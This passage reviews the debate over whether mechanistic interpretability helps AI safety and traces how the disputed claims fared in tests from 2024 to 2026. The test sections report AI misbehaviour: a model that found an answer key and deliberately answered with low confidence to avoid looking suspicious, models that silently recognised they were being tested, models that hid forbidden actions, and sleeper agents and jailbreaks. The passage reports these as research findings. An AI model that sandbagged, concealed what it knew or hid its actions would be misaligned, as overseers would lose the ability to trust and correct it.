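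Segerie preferred work on governance, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, technical research that makes regulation workable, and public outreach. He argued that humanity would survive with enough coordination, but that "there is no such threshold for interpretability". Atomic bombs, for example, are still dangerous even though people fully understand how they work.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that these objections would count against most alignment research, because any technique for building aligned models could also have other uses, and a model could learn to fool any technique that developers optimise against. It seemed to Shah that Segerie was aiming for a very long pause in AI progress, and he wished Segerie had written a post against alignment research in general.

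Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and he had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. A pause was only his secondary goal, after coordination and a culture of safety. He also conceded to another critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that he had not yet made the positive case for governance. His argument about opportunity cost is therefore incomplete, because it holds only if the alternatives are better.

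### How to judge basic research

Ngo thought Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for new science. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers spent too much effort working backward from the outcome they wanted and too little on questions where they could get useful feedback now. Ngo considered interpretability the clearest route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. But based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers, he agreed that people were probably giving it too much weight.

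Segerie objected that people could defend almost any research this way. He saw no alternative to examining each research programme and listing its difficulties. Ngo then proposed his own test, which was that researchers should look for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. He thought interpretability passed this test, and that a stricter one would have ruled out almost all great science.

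One reader doubted that interpretability was the best route even to understanding, and recommended mathematical theories of learning such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks. A good example for Ngo's side came up in the discussion that followed. Researchers had trained a model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The reader agreed that the neural tangent kernel does not explain this.

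Shah defended basic research on different grounds. He saw interpretability as a bet on new tools that people could use to build new alignment techniques or improve old ones. For example, a tool that reveals which topics a model is thinking about could help two AI systems in a debate criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Another tool could help investigators work out whether an alarming incident came from deception or a mistake. He thought such tools would be very hard to predict, so he did not try to plan each project by working backwards from them.

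Shah nevertheless wanted researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at the task. This is close to Casper's position, except that Shah did not expect the methods to beat the alternatives yet. Segerie replied that this was not the best use of resources. He urged DeepMind to put its prestige behind technical papers that would help with coordination, and thought that people outside the big laboratories could do the interpretability research.

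### Greenblatt's standard for success

Ryan Greenblatt took a middle position. He was sceptical only about mechanistic interpretability, and thought methods that start from a model's overall behaviour had a clearer path to being useful. He wrote in his comments on Segerie's post that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so.

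He said such success would mean that researchers could divide a model into parts, pick one at random and almost always explain it very well. By "very well" he meant that the explanation should account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that went into the part. Roughly, an explanation of a whole model that met this standard would let people build a model that worked as well as the original would have with 90% of its training computation. This standard is much harder to meet than explaining 90% of a model's performance, because each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Greenblatt cited the work on curve detectors, which explained about 50% of the loss and, by his estimate, well under 10% of the bits.

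He also estimated how long the explanation would be. Human concepts allow some compression, but he guessed that the text could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model, measured in bits. His figures imply one bit per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters contains 10¹² bits and its explanation at least 10⁹. At 10 bits per word, that is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages of 500 words each. Developers generally store parameters with more precision, and at 16 bits each the explanation would be at least 1.6 billion words. Researchers would also need to be able to query this text to find out, for example, whether the model is deceptively aligned.

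Greenblatt said the field would be much closer if people could explain randomly chosen parts reasonably well, even if it took enormous labour. The explanations they had were heavily cherry-picked and typically still performed worse than much smaller models.

In December, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt still thought current work was very far from being useful, but he was willing to subsidise it before it could compete with other methods, because it seemed promising. One reader guessed that most mechanistic researchers did not think their plans required them to explain nearly all of a model's performance. If those researchers are right, Greenblatt's 200,000 pages are what ruling out deception would require, and more modest uses might need far fewer.

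### The debate with Bushnaq

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, publicly debated Segerie on 23 September 2023 about one point in the critique, whether anyone can reverse-engineer a large network at all. A transcript appeared in October as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, calls Segerie's post largely good and well argued but disagrees with it. It answers the strongest general forms of the criticism instead of its details.

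Bushnaq conceded that most published interpretability research was very bad and that interpretability had essentially no practical use yet, which he considered normal for a new science. He blamed the habit of treating neurons as the basic units. He compared this to having a record of every transistor in a laptop and asking which one is the Safari transistor. It would be better, he said, to first translate the record into something like program code and then study each part of the program separately. Bushnaq believed a similar translation exists for neural networks.

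Bushnaq's main evidence was that networks perform well on inputs that were not in their training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to the same internet data, would be little more than a lookup table and would perform very badly on new inputs. Because GPT-3 handles new inputs well, Bushnaq inferred that it must have learned something much simpler than its list of weights.

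Bushnaq supported this with singular learning theory. A standard statistical measure of complexity counts a model's parameters, assuming that different parameter settings always produce different behaviour. In a neural network, many settings produce the same behaviour. If the best settings form a line instead of a single point, the theory counts the network as having one parameter fewer, and if they form a plane, two fewer. Bushnaq said that the solutions that training finds are massively simpler than the raw parameter count suggests.

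Segerie called this "probably one of the best arguments for the feasibility of interpretability" he had heard, but he pointed out that humans may not be able to understand a description just because it is short. Bushnaq had acknowledged that he was taking a leap of faith in assuming that the description would look like an algorithm somebody could run. Segerie thought it would be easier to write an understandable system from scratch with the help of language models. Bushnaq answered that nobody knew how to write GPT-3 by hand, and that an AI that could do so would be smart enough to scare him.

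Neither Segerie nor Bushnaq expected to find a separate component for lying. Bushnaq wanted to learn how a network represents goals, so that researchers could test theories about how to change them. He shared Segerie's worry that such knowledge would also help people build more capable AI, so he refused to describe how he would look for the hidden structure. Segerie said it was hard to believe in good interpretability research that nobody had published, and the two did not reach agreement.

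## How the disputed claims fared in tests, 2024 to 2026

Around the end of 2024, Segerie reread *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* for an annual review of old posts on the forum LessWrong, and graded its claims one by one. He was still happy to have written it, but he thought interpretability was more feasible than he had in 2023.

He was firmest in withdrawing the claim that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He gave it less than a 10% chance of being true, because even a successful tool would probably not make models much more capable. He was less sure about the longer run, since he could imagine interpretability leading to models that learn from far less data.

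He was more than 90% confident that he had been right about prediction. As far as he knew, nobody had yet used interpretability to predict future systems reliably. He also still thought his central complaint, that people can usually do better without interpretability, was basically right. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task with a purpose beyond interpretability itself. But he no longer thought auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach, only that auditing was much simpler without it. He pointed out that the first major audits of deception had relied on prompts and on studying models' behaviour.

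Researchers at Anthropic had trained simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a trigger, and the probes generalised much better than he expected. He wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Sparse autoencoders had also surprised him. The general idea was not new, and friends of his had tried it without apparent success.

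### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic (2023) concluded that, because of superposition, the neuron is not a natural unit to study. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to give each concept its own number instead.

It takes the list of activations at one point in a model, *x*, and computes a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list as *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*. In the basic version, training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this total as small as possible:

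‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty for every active entry in *f*, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Training therefore favours describing each activation with a few entries of *f* and leaving the rest at zero. Researchers call the entries of *f* latents, and label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model do so.

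Sparse autoencoders are trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so one can score well without finding the concepts that the model uses. Segerie thought that an autoencoder that captured only 65% of the variance in a model's activations would correspond to a very poor model. He also imagined training one on a sleeper agent, using only text without the trigger. It would show no feature for deception, because the deception would never have been active.

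Casper worried about how people had received this work. In a passage Segerie quotes, he wrote that the work had led to a viral claim that interpretability would soon make models safe, and apparently to a policy memo that called safety advocates silly because mechanistic interpretability "was solved".

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user wants to do harm. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Casper had made nearly the same argument in 2023.

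They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's safety training, such as an instruction to play a role. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request, but the task was only to count its words. For the main test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

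The baseline was an ordinary linear probe that could use all the activations, while the other probes were limited to the autoencoder's latents. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better and was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not even fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did significantly worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information about harmful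 intent.

The latents did help the researchers find a fault in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such problems about as well. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they wanted autoencoders to win, but repeatedly saw promising results disappear when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

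Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, though they still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Their results support Casper's demand for baselines more than Segerie's claim that people can do without interpretability, because the linear probe also uses a model's internal activity and is therefore an interpretability tool. Smith and colleagues thought developers could use it now to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

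More elaborate tools had some successes. Segerie mentioned a project that used an autoencoder to control a model's output in a commercial coding task, where prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens and models ignored written instructions. Its developers reported almost no side effects on unrelated prompts. Smith and colleagues considered most such successes niche or contrived, because they involved simple concepts that an autoencoder can easily capture.

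Casper's favourite example was a study in which Schut and colleagues identified new concepts in the workings of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and taught them to expert players, who found them useful. According to Segerie, Casper thought this was perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far, and that its results might be hard to achieve in any other way. It is also the closest microscope AI has come to a success. Segerie replied that AlphaZero is an agent, which microscope AI was meant to avoid, and that future general-purpose systems would probably be able to teach people such concepts directly.

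By late 2026, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples were still hard to beat. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they needed no labelled examples or extra training.

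### Audits of frontier models

The case for interpretability in audits became much stronger in 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced an autoencoder that uses a passage of English in place of a long list of numbers. One copy of the model under study turns an activation into a description. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, was also first author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

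Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that used the method outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

Casper had asked for this kind of comparison, and an interpretability tool performed best. But training directly rewards descriptions only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the activation, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. The blog Astral Codex Ten also warns that models trained to describe activations tend to guess when they lack the relevant information.

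Astral Codex Ten describes further examples from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model accidentally came across an answer key. A tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model had decided to give the right answer with low confidence, since high confidence would "look suspicious". The model then did so. This is close to what people had hoped an audit for deception would find, and the information came from the activations, not the model's written reasoning.

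Anthropic also used a linear probe to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and got figures between 8 and 17%. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the awareness this removed, so a fully unaware model could behave even worse. Anthropic also addressed the problem more directly by writing less obvious tests. That supports Segerie's view that people can often solve such problems without looking inside the model, although here the probe helped researchers estimate the size of the problem.

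Segerie's preferred alternative, monitoring what models write, began to look less dependable. In his review he had leaned towards thinking that models would keep doing their important reasoning in English. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make Hubinger's objection to relying on written reasoning more pressing.

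These results don't show that an audit can establish that a model is safe. The agents' benchmark used a model that people had deliberately made misaligned, and the examples from real audits show what the tools found but not how much they missed. Nanda had once named auditing for deception as one of the main reasons to do interpretability research, but he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

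### Listing a model's features

Segerie's case against enumerative safety rested partly on superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced much of that evidence.

Cammarata has since written that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that *Zoom In* had presented as a hidden car feature. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also believes that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars simply detects a V shape common to both.

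Cammarata blamed the architecture of InceptionV1 for much of what remained hard to interpret in the network. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so a single neuron might stand for many kinds of car.

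Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, had one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Some neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated ideas had expanded step by step from one idea to a neighbouring one. One first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledged that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one function.

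*Media Monitor* also reports a cool response from several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

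Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It measures how a small change in a model's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce each word, averaged over many prompts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the Gospel of John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, so it isn't the mixture of unrelated concepts it first appears to be. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

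Facts were still spread over many neurons, and changing a fact usually meant changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented related concepts, so the researchers could follow how the model recalled the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, measured how few neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

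In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest about 286,000. The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left out of their count one expert that is always active. Including it raised the share that the Qwen model keeps under their rule from about 8% to about 18%.

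Even if each neuron is easier to understand, a complete account of a large model may still be enormous. Greenblatt's stricter standard, which is based on training computation, would be even harder to meet.

If Cammarata is right, Segerie's argument from superposition is much weaker, because people would have a definite list of neurons to examine instead of countless combinations. Segerie's other argument, that features are not dangerous in themselves, is unaffected. Even a perfectly clear neuron for lies might help a model tell a lie, recognise one or write a novel about a liar.

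A developer who removed every feature with an alarming label could make a model less safe, and the tests of Mythos Preview illustrate this better than Segerie's example of a gun. When the model took overly aggressive actions on the computer it was using, Anthropic's researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking those features made the model more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back.

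In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but recalled that mechanistic interpretability was originally supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in new situations, including the behaviour of future models. In a case like Segerie's imaginary sleeper agent, a neuron's label can be accurate for all the text that researchers have examined and still omit what the neuron does when the trigger appears.

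### Automatic explanations

Researchers have made some progress on the automation that Casper wanted. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used language models to write explanations of neurons. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

Tigges and colleagues got far better results. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe the neurons in plain English, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

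Random text is an easy contrast, so the researchers also ran a more demanding test. They switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and in its place supplied the activations that its description implied. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage, which is the sort of evidence Casper had asked for.

But these are mostly hypotheses about individual parts. Casper's harder problem was to work out the algorithm that many parts carry out together. Tigges and colleagues began this work by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. At the end of 2024, Segerie still considered the circuit for choosing between two names roughly the most interesting one found in a language model. Automatic descriptions can also leave out half of a neuron's role. The standard description of the "John" neuron covered when it activates but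 didn't mention the name John.

### What researchers now aim for

The two interpretability teams whose work figures most in these tests have both changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. They recommended choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. They advised designing new methods only when those fail. Curiosity-driven work could continue, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the results.

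Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and that it now concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributed the change less to disappointment than to investigators' need to know what Claude and other AI systems had been "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

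These aims are close to Casper's but further from Segerie's, because both teams kept working on interpretability. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change by reviving Ngo's argument against Segerie, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. Requiring results within ten years would have made this even harder.

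*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects on more practical grounds that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and a simpler method may still do better on the chosen task. If results on that task also determine which projects continue, researchers cannot pursue understanding for its own sake either. This is a real drawback of Casper's standard, but sparse autoencoders repeatedly failed to beat strong baselines, which shows why researchers wanted some outside check.

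In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defends the search for understanding, despite his doubts about Cammarata's essay. Some sceptics regard AI as engineering and would rather improve models than stop to develop theories. Potts thinks this may be a reasonable way to "wait and see", but that they should hope somebody else is taking the opposite approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most urgent case for interpretability, arguing that recent advances had made it possible to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and that people are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand their own creations.
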